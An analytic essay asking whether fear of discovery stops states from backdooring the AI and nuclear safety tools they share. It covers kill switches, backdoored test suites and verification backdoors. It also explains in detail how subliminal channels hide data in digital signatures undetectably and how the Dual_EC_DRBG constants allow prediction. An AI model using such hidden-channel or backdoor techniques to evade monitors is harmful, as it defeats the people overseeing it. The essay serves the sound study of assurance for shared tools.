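# Whether fear of discovery deters a state from backdooring the safety tools it shares

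## Safety tools shared between rivals, and what a backdoor in one would be

In 1962 and 1963 the United States chose to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon by keeping it from arming until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. That December John McNaughton, general counsel of the Defense Department, described them in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues through the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings where researchers from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons.

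The United States had good reason to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A rogue Soviet officer or a panicked crew could start a war that neither government wanted, and American cities would burn in it. The locks left the Soviet government as able to fire as before, so Moscow could adopt the idea without weakening its deterrent. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) treats the case as an example of a general pattern in which the state that leads in a technology may share it unasked if sharing serves its own interest and is technically feasible. Both conditions held for PALs. Each side saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive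 about their weapons.

A shared safety tool is a device, program, model, dataset or method that one state gives another for such a purpose. The state that provides it is the supplier, and the state that would use it is the recipient. The recipient's obvious worry is that a rival's tool may contain a backdoor, a hidden way in for the supplier. A common reply is that no supplier would risk it, because discovery would do the supplier too much harm. The question hardly arises for a lock simple enough to describe in a speech, but it does for the far more complicated tools that people now propose to share for artificial intelligence.

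### From nuclear locks to AI

Jason Matheny, who sat on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and later led the RAND Corporation, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The commission, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and defence, came close to making this official advice in its final report of 2021. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* urged the government to fund research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using an autonomous weapon or reprogramming its key settings. It added that the United States could, if appropriate, share these methods with Russia and China. The motive was the same as in 1962. The commissioners expected both countries to test AI-enabled weapons less than the United States does before fielding them, and feared that a malfunction could cause unintended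 escalation.

The recommendation is tentative. In an endnote, the NSCAI cites PALs as the precedent but doubts whether AI has an equivalent, meaning a technology that lowers the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without also making the weapon much better at fighting. The endnote dates the sharing of PALs to the 1970s, whereas Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's history of such transfers, date it to the early 1960s. The chapter summary on the NSCAI website keeps the call for research but omits the sentence about Russia and China.

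A lock on a bomb does not change its yield, but a method that makes a targeting model more reliable also makes it more useful to its owner. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This made language models safer and also improved their performance. A potential supplier of AI safety tools therefore has a reason to hesitate, apart from any concern about backdoors.

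The same paper lists four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may push forward dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It may help the rival catch up.
- It may expose secrets in other sensitive fields, such as the weak points of the national infrastructure.
- It may give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by inserting backdoors into systems that it can reach because of the cooperation.

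Only the last of these concerns what a state lets in. The others concern what gets out, and they weigh mainly on the supplier.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply the four risks to four areas of work. They judge verification research (technical ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) and writing shared protocols to be less challenging than building shared infrastructure or jointly evaluating models. This ranking covers all four risks together, and one based only on tampering would be a little different. Protocols would be safest, because agreeing on a written practice gives nobody access to an AI system, although a state can still shape a standard to favour its own industry. Infrastructure would rank poorly, since a collaborator could plant a backdoor in it and many later projects would depend on it. Jointly written test questions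 carry little risk, but a joint testing exercise may require each side to open its models and test systems to the other.

The paper ranks verification as suitable for cooperation but warns of "verification backdoors", which would let a state that helped build a checking mechanism later fake its own compliance. According to the paper, how hard a backdoor would be to hide varies greatly from one mechanism to another. It recommends developing the whole mechanism in the open and paying outsiders to find faults in it. These conclusions are reasoned judgement, and the paper does not estimate how often collaborators tamper. Its analysis mostly concerns joint work, where each side can watch the other, which is an easier case than a tool that one state builds alone and hands over.

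### What Washington and Beijing have discussed in 2026

The United States and China have resumed official talks on AI, but the talks stop well short of sharing tools. A first intergovernmental meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, dealt with military uses of AI but brought together badly matched teams, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reported that the two presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue. At a second summit, in Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's (2026) Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese account, describes the dialogue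 as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with a round due in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. As announced, the plans consist of a forum and an emergency line, neither of which involves one government running the other's software.

Proposals from outside government go somewhat further. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* argued that government technical experts should share limited information about misuse and safety incidents, and cited Soviet–American work on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection as a precedent. In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents reached an understanding that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre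 in Beijing, wants to extend that principle to other strategic systems, starting in unofficial talks between experts. It has held fourteen rounds of such talks with the Brookings Institution on AI and international security since October 2019. The proposal closest to shared assurance for military systems came in June 2026 from Teng, an adviser to the George H. W. Bush Foundation for US-China Relations. In China Daily, Teng asked both governments to align their safety standards for advanced models that could affect military decision-making and other fields.

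A common standard is still only a document. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, whose proposal PYMNTS summarised, would limit the talks to narrow technical risk management and settle access to American models and export controls elsewhere. That is sensible diplomacy, but it excludes the kinds of sharing most open to tampering before anyone has discussed them. Nuclear security shows how easily such cooperation shrinks. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. Rivalry has since derailed the official work, and NTI (2026), an American non-profit, co-hosted an expert dialogue there in July to keep the conversation going.

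### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a deliberate hidden feature or weakness that lets the supplier read, alter or disable what the recipient uses the tool for. Several other things that recipients dislike are not backdoors, because they are accidental, disclosed, or give the supplier no power over the recipient's system.

A backdoor differs from an honest flaw in the supplier's intent. Suppose that a program for testing targeting models never tries them on images taken in fog. This is a flaw if a programmer forgot about fog, but a backdoor if a ministry ordered the omission so that the recipient would field a model that fails in fog. The code could be identical in both cases, so an inspector who finds the gap would not yet know why it is there. The distinction is harder to draw when the supplier makes an innocent mistake, notices it after delivery and keeps quiet in order to exploit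 it. It seems right to call that a backdoor from the moment the supplier decides to stay silent, even though the supplier planted nothing and could plausibly deny everything.

A disclosed remote control fails the second condition. A supplier might insist on an agreement that lets it switch a tool off from abroad. The recipient may find the term insulting, but because it knows about this power, it can refuse, ask for something in return, or keep a spare system that the supplier cannot switch off.

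A supplier also picks up intelligence merely by working with the recipient. Engineers who install a tool see the building, meet the staff and hear what goes wrong. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of inspectors who enter a data centre to check how much computing power it holds and also learn about its hardware, vulnerabilities and security systems. The recipient loses this information even if nobody has tampered with the tool. States have sometimes handled this problem by agreeing in advance on what the visitor may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members make unarmed flights over each other's territory, the aircraft carried only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off.

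The powers a backdoor gives its owner have different requirements. To read the recipient's secrets, the supplier must get information out of the recipient's system. For example, a program that monitors a fleet of armed drones for loss of control keeps logs, and those logs might carry the drones' positions in digits that look like routine timing data. This kind of hidden channel sends secret information inside messages that appear to carry only permitted information. It can give the supplier intelligence every day, but the recipient could notice it in any day's traffic.

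A backdoor can alter what the tool reports or what the guarded system does. For example, a backdoored test suite could pass a model that mistakes one type of aircraft for a friendly one. The recipient would then have misplaced confidence in its own weapon, and no data would have to leave the country.

A backdoor meant to disable a system is a kill switch, which lets the supplier stop the system at a time it chooses. A safety lock is an unusually good place to hide one because the lock is designed to stop the weapon from working, so a shutdown triggered by the supplier would look at first like an ordinary fault or a wrong code. A kill switch also needs no regular communication with the supplier. It can lie dormant for years until a crisis, when the supplier needs to get only one signal through.

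### The forms that sharing can take

A supplier's opportunity to tamper depends heavily on what it hands over. The table lists the forms from least to most exposed to tampering, with an invented military example of each.

| What the supplier shares | Military AI example | What the recipient takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | The suggestion that autonomous weapons should halt before escalating until a human approves | That the idea is sound |
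| A published method | A written procedure for testing whether a target-recognition model can tell ambulances from troop carriers | That the procedure catches the failures that matter |
| Source code | A program that runs those tests on the recipient's own computers | That its reviewers have missed nothing in the code |
| Model weights | A trained model that watches the controller of a drone swarm and flags orders outside its mission | How the model behaves on inputs nobody has tried |
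| A finished device | A sealed chip that lets a missile's guidance software run only after a valid code arrives | The design of the chip, its manufacture and the software inside it |
| A service that the supplier runs | A laboratory in the supplier's country that tests the recipient's targeting model and sends back a report | The honesty of the laboratory, and what it does with the model afterwards |

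The first example adapts an NSCAI suggestion that the United States, Russia and China agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems. Each state would write its own software, so a rival would have little chance to plant a backdoor in it. The information about PALs that the Soviet Union received in 1962 and 1963 belongs in the same part of the table, somewhere between an idea and a method. When later offers of help with PALs went beyond description, the recipients feared hidden switches.

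A recipient given the source code can read every line and build the program itself, but it has to consider whether its reviewers are good enough to find a backdoor. Governments already share code of this kind, though with friendlier partners. Bucknall and colleagues note that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot testing exercise with Inspect, a British evaluation platform, and Moonshot, a Singaporean one. They think a supplier can probably share such high-level testing software without revealing sensitive details of its national infrastructure.

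Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. A recipient can copy them and run them on an isolated machine, but it cannot read them as it would read a program, and having them does not reveal what the model will do on every input. With a device, the recipient may also have to destroy a chip to examine it, and even then it has examined only that chip. A service is worse still, because the recipient has to send its own model abroad and the supplier can change the service soon after it passes inspection.

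The order is not strict. A method that depends on unexplained numbers chosen by the supplier may deserve more suspicion than a short, readable program, and compiled code is closer to a sealed device than to source code. A recipient that installs whatever updates the supplier sends each month is in effect using a service.

The states that benefit most from receiving a finished device tend to be the least able to check it for a backdoor. A state with strong engineers can turn an idea into a working safeguard, as the Soviet Union could with locks. A state without them gets little from an idea and much more from a finished device.

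## The argument that fear of discovery is enough

A state that cannot examine a tool properly needs some other reason to trust it, and the supplier's fear of being caught could be one.

The clearest statements of this argument come from debates about exports. In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European news reports raised the possibility that Washington could switch off the F-35 stealth fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied this in a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025), citing the programme's "global partnership" but no technical evidence. Isaac Seitz, a defence columnist, explained the reasoning in National Security Journal's *The F-35 Stealth Fighter ‘Kill Switch’ No One Wants to Talk About*. He expected that someone would eventually find a kill switch, and that the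 United States would then lose its credibility as a partner, customers would cancel every pending F-35 contract, and existing operators would rush to replace their aircraft.

Scott Sykes, a spokesman for the Chinese network equipment maker Huawei, said in The Register's *Spy back doors?* (2014) that the company would lose 65 per cent of its business overnight if anyone proved that its equipment was used to spy for Beijing. He said this would be "corporate suicide". The figure was the share of Huawei's business outside China, so Sykes was assuming that every foreign customer would leave at once.

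The American chipmaker Nvidia made a similar case in August 2025. China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 AI chips contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. David Reber, the company's chief security officer, replied in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and be a gift to hackers.

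Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, has given a reason to fear discovery that does not depend on reputation. In evidence to the House of Lords, he said that an adversary that discovered a kill switch in the F-35 could use it against America's own aircraft (International Relations and Defence Committee, *The UK's future relationship with the US*, 2025). This risk would restrain a supplier that uses the same tool itself, but not one that puts the backdoor only in the copies it gives away. Export versions do sometimes differ, and Bronk recalled President Trump's suggestion that allies might get a version of the next American fighter degraded by 10 per cent.

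Bucknall and colleagues supply part of this argument in their writing on AI cooperation. They expect open development to make sabotage more likely to be discovered, but they do not claim that this would stop a state from trying.

Nvidia, Huawei and the Pentagon all had something to sell, and a supplier would deny having a backdoor whether or not it had one. According to Crypto Museum, the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG always denied such accusations, which turned out to be true. The recipient therefore learns almost nothing from the denial and has to judge the reasoning behind it.

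### The five premises

The full argument needs five premises:

1. The supplier wants the recipient to adopt the tool, and wants the tool to work.
2. Someone is likely enough to find a backdoor.
3. Exposure would cost the supplier a great deal.
4. The people who decide whether to insert the backdoor would bear that cost and weigh it.
5. The gain from the backdoor is smaller than the expected cost of exposure.

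The public versions of the argument are mostly about how much exposure would hurt the state. Seitz asserts in a parenthesis that the backdoor would be discovered, Sykes doesn't estimate how likely proof is, and neither estimates how much the state would gain from spying.

If a backdoor is discovered, the supplier suffers losses including trust, trade, later cooperation and intelligence. With an ordinary export, fear of these losses is most of what holds the supplier back. With a safety tool, the supplier has another reason not to tamper, because it benefits from the tool too. If tampering makes the tool work less well, the supplier is worse off even if nobody finds out.

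### When a backdoor pays

A small model lets us compare these quantities. Let b be the yearly value of the intelligence from the backdoor, s the safety value that the supplier loses each year because of the tampering, h the chance that someone discovers the backdoor in a given year, and C the exposure cost. Assume that h is constant and that b and s both end at discovery. C then excludes future intelligence from this backdoor, because ending b at discovery already accounts for that loss, but it includes the loss of any other spying operations that the discovery exposes.

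The backdoor survives its first t years with probability (1 − h)^t. If the supplier discounts the future at a yearly rate r, a dollar in t years' time is worth 1/(1 + r)^t today. Multiplying these together gives each year's weight in the sum, which is k^t, where k = (1 − h)/(1 + r). The expected gain, discounted to the present, is

(b − s)(1 + k + k² + …) = (b − s)/(1 − k).

In every year that the backdoor reaches, the supplier also runs a chance h of having to pay C. The expected cost is therefore

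hC(1 + k + k² + …) = hC/(1 − k).

The two sums have the same positive denominator, so it cancels when we compare them. A supplier that follows this calculation inserts the backdoor only if

**b − s > hC.**

The discount rate has dropped out because it appeared only in k. In each year that the backdoor survives, the supplier weighs the same b − s against the same hC, and discounting shrinks both by the same factor. Patient and impatient suppliers therefore agree on whether a backdoor is worth inserting, although a patient supplier values a worthwhile backdoor more.

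Patience does matter in some related cases. The damage from lost trust may take decades to appear, so a supplier that cares little about the distant future will assign C a lower value. If the backdoor is expensive to build, an impatient supplier is also less willing to pay now for intelligence later. A backdoor saved for a war needs a different calculation because its gain comes all at once.

The table uses an invented exposure cost of $10 billion and sets s at zero.

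| Yearly chance of discovery | Average time until discovery | Chance of staying hidden for ten years | Fear of discovery deters only gains below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 82% | $200 million a year |
| 5% | 20 years | 60% | $500 million a year |
| 20% | 5 years | 11% | $2 billion a year |

If h, the annual chance of discovery, is 2%, a backdoor worth $200 million a year lasts fifty years on average and brings in $10 billion, which equals the cost of exposure. With a constant h, discovery is certain in the long run, but by then the supplier may have gained more than it loses from exposure. Seitz's point that someone would eventually find a kill switch therefore does little to show that fear of discovery would deter a supplier.

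Suppose a backdoor yields $400 million a year and has a 2% yearly chance of discovery. If tampering doesn't reduce the supplier's own safety (s = 0), the supplier inserts the backdoor, because the gain exceeds the expected loss from discovery of $200 million a year. If tampering weakens the tool enough that the supplier also loses $250 million a year in safety, the net gain falls to $150 million, which is less than the expected loss from discovery, so the supplier leaves the tool alone.

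A loss of that size is plausible for a tool that prevents wars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tool cuts the yearly chance of an accidental war from 0.2% to 0.1%, and that the supplier puts the cost of such a war at $5 trillion. The tool is then worth $5 billion a year to the supplier, and a backdoor that made it 5% less effective would cost $250 million a year. But a backdoor that only copies information out may leave the protection intact. Then s is close to zero, and fear of discovery has to deter the supplier on its own.

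There is some reason to think h has risen. Peter Swire, who served on the group that reviewed American surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks, argued in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that secrets which might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. h is about 2.7% if a secret has an even chance of lasting 25 years, and about 21% if it has an even chance of lasting only three. With the same $10 billion exposure cost, that change would raise the largest annual gain that fear of discovery can outweigh from about $270 million to about $2.1 billion.

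One of Swire's reasons applies directly to backdoors. Cold War listening posts mostly sat outside the target's territory and gave the target no clue, whereas an intruder inside the target's own systems can set off an alarm. The recipient of a backdoored tool can examine it for years. Swire's most prominent examples, however, are Snowden's leaks and the theft of 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office. These show how insiders and hackers expose secrets, but they are little evidence of how often an engineer finds a hidden flaw in a device.

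### Does a likelier discovery deter more than a costlier one?

In the model, h and C matter only through their product, so a 2% chance of losing $20 billion deters exactly as much as a 4% chance of losing $10 billion. Real criminals do not seem to respond this way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

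The evidence that harsher sentences deter is thin. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a comparable group with only one such conviction, a modest effect for a heavy penalty. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18, yet a careful study of individual crime histories found no clear drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either.

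More police, on the other hand, reliably meant less crime. Crime fell around the National Mall in Washington when terrorism alerts brought extra officers there. Seven of nine evaluations of patrols concentrated in high-crime places also found significant reductions in crime.

Severity still matters to some degree. In one experiment, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. Nagin takes this as a reminder that certainty deters only if it leads to a "distasteful consequence". A state that was sure it would be caught but expected only a week of bad headlines would have little to fear.

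Nagin also breaks certainty into a chain of probabilities: that the police catch the offender, prosecutors bring charges, a court convicts, and a punishment follows. Discovering a backdoor involves a similar chain: suspecting that it exists, attributing it to whoever put it there, and proving this to others. Other states then have to decide whether to punish the supplier.

A high chance of suspicion can deter a supplier only weakly if the full penalty also requires attribution, proof and a response. Suppose that the recipient has a 20% chance each year of coming to suspect a backdoor. If it then has a 50% chance of working out who was responsible, a 40% chance of proving it, and a 50% chance that anyone acts on the proof, the supplier has only a 2% chance a year of facing the full penalty. If that penalty is $10 billion, it deters the supplier only from backdoors worth less than $200 million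 a year, compared with $2 billion if suspicion alone were enough to trigger it. Anyone who defends the argument on the grounds that backdoors arouse suspicion needs to say which of these stages harms the supplier.

Findings about burglars may not carry over to governments. An intelligence agency can employ people to work out the odds of being caught, and several offices may have to approve an operation. No court sets the penalty for a state, and the governments that might impose one may need the supplier's help with something else.

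Deterrence also depends on the type of crime. When the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. A backdoor resembles fraud more than robbery, because it works only while the victim fails to notice. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being present, which makes it look too risky to attempt, and finds little strong evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. For a shared tool, the closest equivalent to police presence is inspection before use. But a recipient that comes to expect honest tools has less reason to keep inspecting them, which makes tampering safer again.

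Officials' incentives do suggest that the certainty of discovery deters more than its severity. An agency head who would lose the job over a $10 billion scandal would also lose it over a $20 billion one, so a higher exposure cost may add nothing to that person's fear. A higher h would add to it, because the chance that the scandal breaks during a four-year term is about 8% if h is 2%, and 59% if h is 20%. Nagin's studies do not test this argument, but it suggests that a recipient should not count on a huge exposure cost to make up for a small chance of discovery.

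### What evidence would refute each premise

If one of the premises is false, the supplier may still have some other reason not to backdoor the tool, but the recipient can no longer rely on fear of discovery.

The claim that the supplier wants the tool to work would fail if there were records of a state knowingly weakening a safeguard whose failure would also hurt it, or offering one mainly to gain access. A backdoor that left the protection intact would be consistent with the claim, since a supplier can want the tool to work and also want to gather intelligence through it.

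Backdoors that went undetected for many years, even though capable people had examined the equipment, would be evidence against the claim that someone is likely to find a backdoor. The historical record is a biased sample because it includes only backdoors that came to light, and the best-hidden ones may be missing. Experiments in which one team plants a backdoor and another searches for it avoid this problem.

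Expert testimony on the F-35 is mixed. Bronk told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the Americans test the aircraft exhaustively and that Britain then runs its own tests. Sophy Antrobus of King's College London, who appeared alongside Bronk, relayed another academic's argument that the aircraft has roughly nine million lines of code and so many contractors that an incompetent individual could cause a failure without any government's involvement. So much code also makes it harder to tell a planted flaw from an accidental one. Even a high chance of discovery will not deter the supplier's officials if they are convinced that nobody will find their work.

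If states and companies caught planting backdoors kept most of their customers, allies and agreements, that would weaken the claim that exposure seriously harms them. Their losses should be compared with those of suppliers that were only suspected. Australia had already barred Huawei from bidding for work on its national broadband network by 2014, although, as The Register noted, a British parliamentary inquiry had offered no evidence of a backdoor. A supplier that loses contracts even when it is honest has less left to lose by cheating.

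Reber's historical example is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, encrypted communications but kept a way for the government to read them. Reber says that this undermined users' confidence. Because Washington had announced the access, the episode shows how people react to a backdoor they know about, but not what happens to a state that hid one.

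Evidence that one body decides and another pays would weaken the claim that the deciders bear and weigh the cost. Sykes's 65 per cent would have come out of Huawei's revenue, whereas any intelligence would have gone to the Chinese government. A foreign agency might not even need the company's consent. Documents disclosed by Snowden show that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers and planned to put its own backdoors into Huawei's firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. If someone had found such backdoors, Huawei might well have taken the blame.

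An agency that would suffer from exposure may still misjudge the harm. Swire argued that intelligence agencies are so closed that they struggle to predict how outsiders will react to a secret programme, and urged them to ask how each operation would look on a newspaper's front page. Records of what officials discussed before approving a backdoor would be the best evidence on this point, especially if diplomats and trade officials had no part in the discussion. Some officials may also foresee the harm and accept it. Reber was responding to people, including American policymakers, who wanted chips with off switches that could work without the user's knowledge.

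The argument assumes that a supplier gains less from a backdoor than it expects to lose from exposure. That gain, b, should include only intelligence or control that the supplier could not have obtained in another way. The F-35 favours the argument because a hidden switch would add little to the power Washington already has over its allies' jets. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that Washington could quickly hobble an ally's F-35s by withholding maintenance, spare parts and access to American computer networks. But a rival that runs a shared safety program on its own isolated machines may depend on the supplier for nothing else, so a backdoor could be the supplier's only means of access.

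## How deliberate weaknesses have been hidden in ciphers and treaty monitors

The closest technical precedent for a backdoor in a shared safety tool comes from a monitoring scheme that the United States considered in 1978. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Gustavus Simmons (1998) recalls that the scheme would have let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab, found that the Soviet part of the equipment could also have secretly transmitted the missiles' locations.

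*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a plan to shuffle 100 American missiles among 1,000 silos on giant trucks. Observers would be unable to tell whether a truck was loaded, so a Soviet first strike would have had to hit every silo. To show that the silos held no more than 100 missiles, a Soviet sensor in each one would report a single bit, missile or no missile, and an American facility would relay the report to Moscow. The Soviet Union would thus have supplied the tool to the United States, which would have had to house it.

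The sensors would sit on American soil and their reports would pass through American hands, so the United States could have hidden extra missiles by changing "missile" to "no missile" on the way. To prevent this, the Soviet Union needed each report to carry a digital signature that it could verify and the United States could not forge. A digital signature is a number that the sensor computes from the message and a secret key, and others can check it without knowing the key. The United States also needed to read each report in full before letting it leave, because an encrypted message could have contained anything.

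Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* how a cipher with two different keys can meet both demands. The sensor keeps the encryption key, and the host country receives the decryption key. The host can then read every message and confirm that it contains only the agreed report, but it cannot encrypt one of its own. The receiver accepts a message only if the decrypted text contains a prearranged pattern. If the pattern is 16 zero bits at the end, a forger who guesses at random will succeed about once in 65,536 tries.

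According to *Information Hiding*, an annotated bibliography that summarises Simmons's history, the silo sensors would have applied a Soviet cipher and then an American one. Simmons explained in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) that such chains are used because each side needs to trust only the part it contributed. Experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was to help with the hardware.

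### How a signature can carry extra bits

The weak point was that the Soviet Union could choose its own cipher. Simmons noticed that if it chose one invented by the computer scientist Michael Rabin, each report would have two valid encrypted forms, and the choice between them could carry a hidden bit.

Rabin's cipher squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number. Suppose a toy version divides by 77, and 4 stands for "missile present". To sign this report, the sensor must send a number whose square leaves the remainder 4. Both 2 and 9 work, because 2² = 4 and 9² = 81 = 77 + 4. The American checker squares whichever number arrives, gets the remainder 4, and correctly concludes that the report is "missile present". But the sensor's designers could have decided that 2 also means a hidden 0 and 9 a hidden 1.

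Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos, so ten reports would have been enough to reveal which silo a sensor's "missile" reports came from. The sensor would have needed to hold something that identified its silo, such as a serial number that Soviet technicians could match to a location. Simmons called this kind of hidden channel "subliminal".

Later signature methods left much more room. In a scheme that Taher ElGamal published in the mid-1980s, the signer picks a fresh random number r for every signature. The message m, the signer's secret key u, and the two parts of the signature, x and y, then satisfy

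**m = ux + ry**

in an arithmetic that, like the toy example, keeps only remainders. Simmons's trick was to put the hidden message in place of the random r. The signature still passes every check, because the check does not depend on how the signer chose r. A receiver who knows u can rearrange the equation to r = (m − ux)/y and read the hidden message. About a third of the transmitted bits then carry the open report, a third guard against forgery, and a third carry the secret.

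This method has a drawback for both sides, since anyone who holds the signer's secret key can also forge its signatures. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes a cruder method that does not require the receiver to know the key. The sensor tries random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature match its silo number. That takes about a thousand tries on average, which is little work for a computer. Each further hidden bit doubles the work, so the method suits short secrets such as a location, and longer ones must be split across many reports.

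### What the host could have noticed

American monitors could not have detected hidden information in a single report, even in principle, because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, an honest sensor could have produced the same signature by chance. For the ElGamal version and a similar one, Simmons argued that an outsider would find it as hard to detect the channel as to break the signature scheme itself. The same ten bits coming repeatedly from the same silo might still leave a trace over many reports, but a careful designer would scramble them with a secret key so that they looked different each time.

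The hidden channel need not make the tool worse at its job. In Simmons's first construction it did, because every hidden bit used up one of the bits that protected against forgery. With 16 protective bits, hiding ten would have raised a forger's chance of success from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64, giving the Soviet Union good reason to worry. The signature schemes had bits that weren't needed to prevent forgery, so a supplier that badly wanted the tool to work could have used them for the channel without making forgery easier.

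Inspecting the device could have revealed more than reading its messages. A sensor that retries signatures until it produces a suitable one contains a program for doing so, which an engineer able to read it might spot. Designers of sensors for a nuclear test ban also worried about hidden functions. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, they proposed that one side build several devices and the other dismantle a sample.

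Simmons found the problem before anyone had built a sensor, by asking what a hostile supplier could do with the freedom that the design allowed. This gives some support to the view that someone will find a backdoor, although earlier reviewers had missed the problem. Simmons had also found only an opportunity, and there is no evidence that the Soviet Union planned to use it. The application was secret, so when he first published the idea in 1983, he presented it as a puzzle about two prisoners who pass notes through a warden.

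Five years later, *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed a way to prevent hidden messages. The host country acts as an "active warden" and alters the messages as they pass, multiplying the sensor's supposedly random number by a truly random number of its own. The product is random whatever the sensor chose, so a message hidden in that choice is lost, but the receiver can still confirm that the report is genuine. The sensor could still signal a single bit by deliberately making the exchange fail, but the host would see the failure. Desmedt noted that information can also leak through physical features, such as small variations in timing, which need separate precautions.

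The United States never used the silo scheme, and some of its history remains unclear, although this does not affect the mathematics, which anyone can check. Simmons published the story almost twenty years after the event and names the Minuteman, but Science for the People's *Launch On Warning* applies the phrase "shell game" to the MX, a larger missile that the Air Force would have moved along tracks between shelters. The bibliography names Rabin's cipher as the dangerous choice, whereas Anderson and colleagues describe a weakness in an early scheme based on discrete logarithms, the mathematics behind ElGamal's signatures. They also write that the two governments had decided to exchange sensors, while Simmons writes only that the United States was considering it.

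### A suspicion that was mostly wrong

In the early 1990s the US government proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), as a national standard for digital signatures. Simmons concluded that it was "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". In *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, May (1993) reposted the abstract of Simmons's paper to a mailing list for privacy activists. May had received a copy of the paper in an envelope with no return address, along with a note claiming that Simmons had resigned from Sandia over writing it. People who knew Simmons denied the claim.

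Some readers inferred that the NSA had chosen the DSA's design for its hidden channels. A senior NSA official denied this at a conference in 1993, and Anderson and colleagues later showed that he was right. They found that ElGamal's original scheme has a large hidden channel that doesn't require the signer to give up the whole secret key, and that the DSA's design happens to block it. Simmons was correct that the DSA can carry hidden bits, but so can any signature that involves a random choice. A recipient that treats every such channel as a backdoor will accuse honest suppliers, and it took about three years to clear the DSA's designers.

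A decade later cryptographers raised a similar suspicion about another NSA design, and this time they had much better grounds.

### Two constants in a random-number standard

Encryption depends on keys that outsiders cannot guess, so every secure device needs a source of unpredictable numbers. Most use a generator, a program that starts from a secret number, computes a stream of random-looking output, and keeps updating the secret. Anyone who learns the current secret number can compute all the output that follows, including the keys.

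In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four such generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was far slower than the others and relied on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve. The multiplication is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it, so an outsider given Q and a multiple of Q cannot work out the multiplier.

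Call the generator's current secret number n. It produces its output in these steps:

1. It multiplies Q by n and publishes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point, after cutting off 16 bits.
2. It multiplies P by n, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number.
3. It repeats both steps with the new number.

The output comes from nQ and the next secret from nP. If P and Q are unrelated, seeing the first is no help in finding the second. But suppose that whoever chose the constants picked a secret number d and made P equal to d times Q. That person can take one block of output and try all 65,536 ways of restoring the missing 16 bits, one of which gives the point nQ. Multiplying this point by d gives

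**d(nQ) = n(dQ) = nP,**

which is the point that contains the generator's next secret number. From there the owner of d can predict everything that follows, and the next piece of output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right. A laptop can do this quickly.

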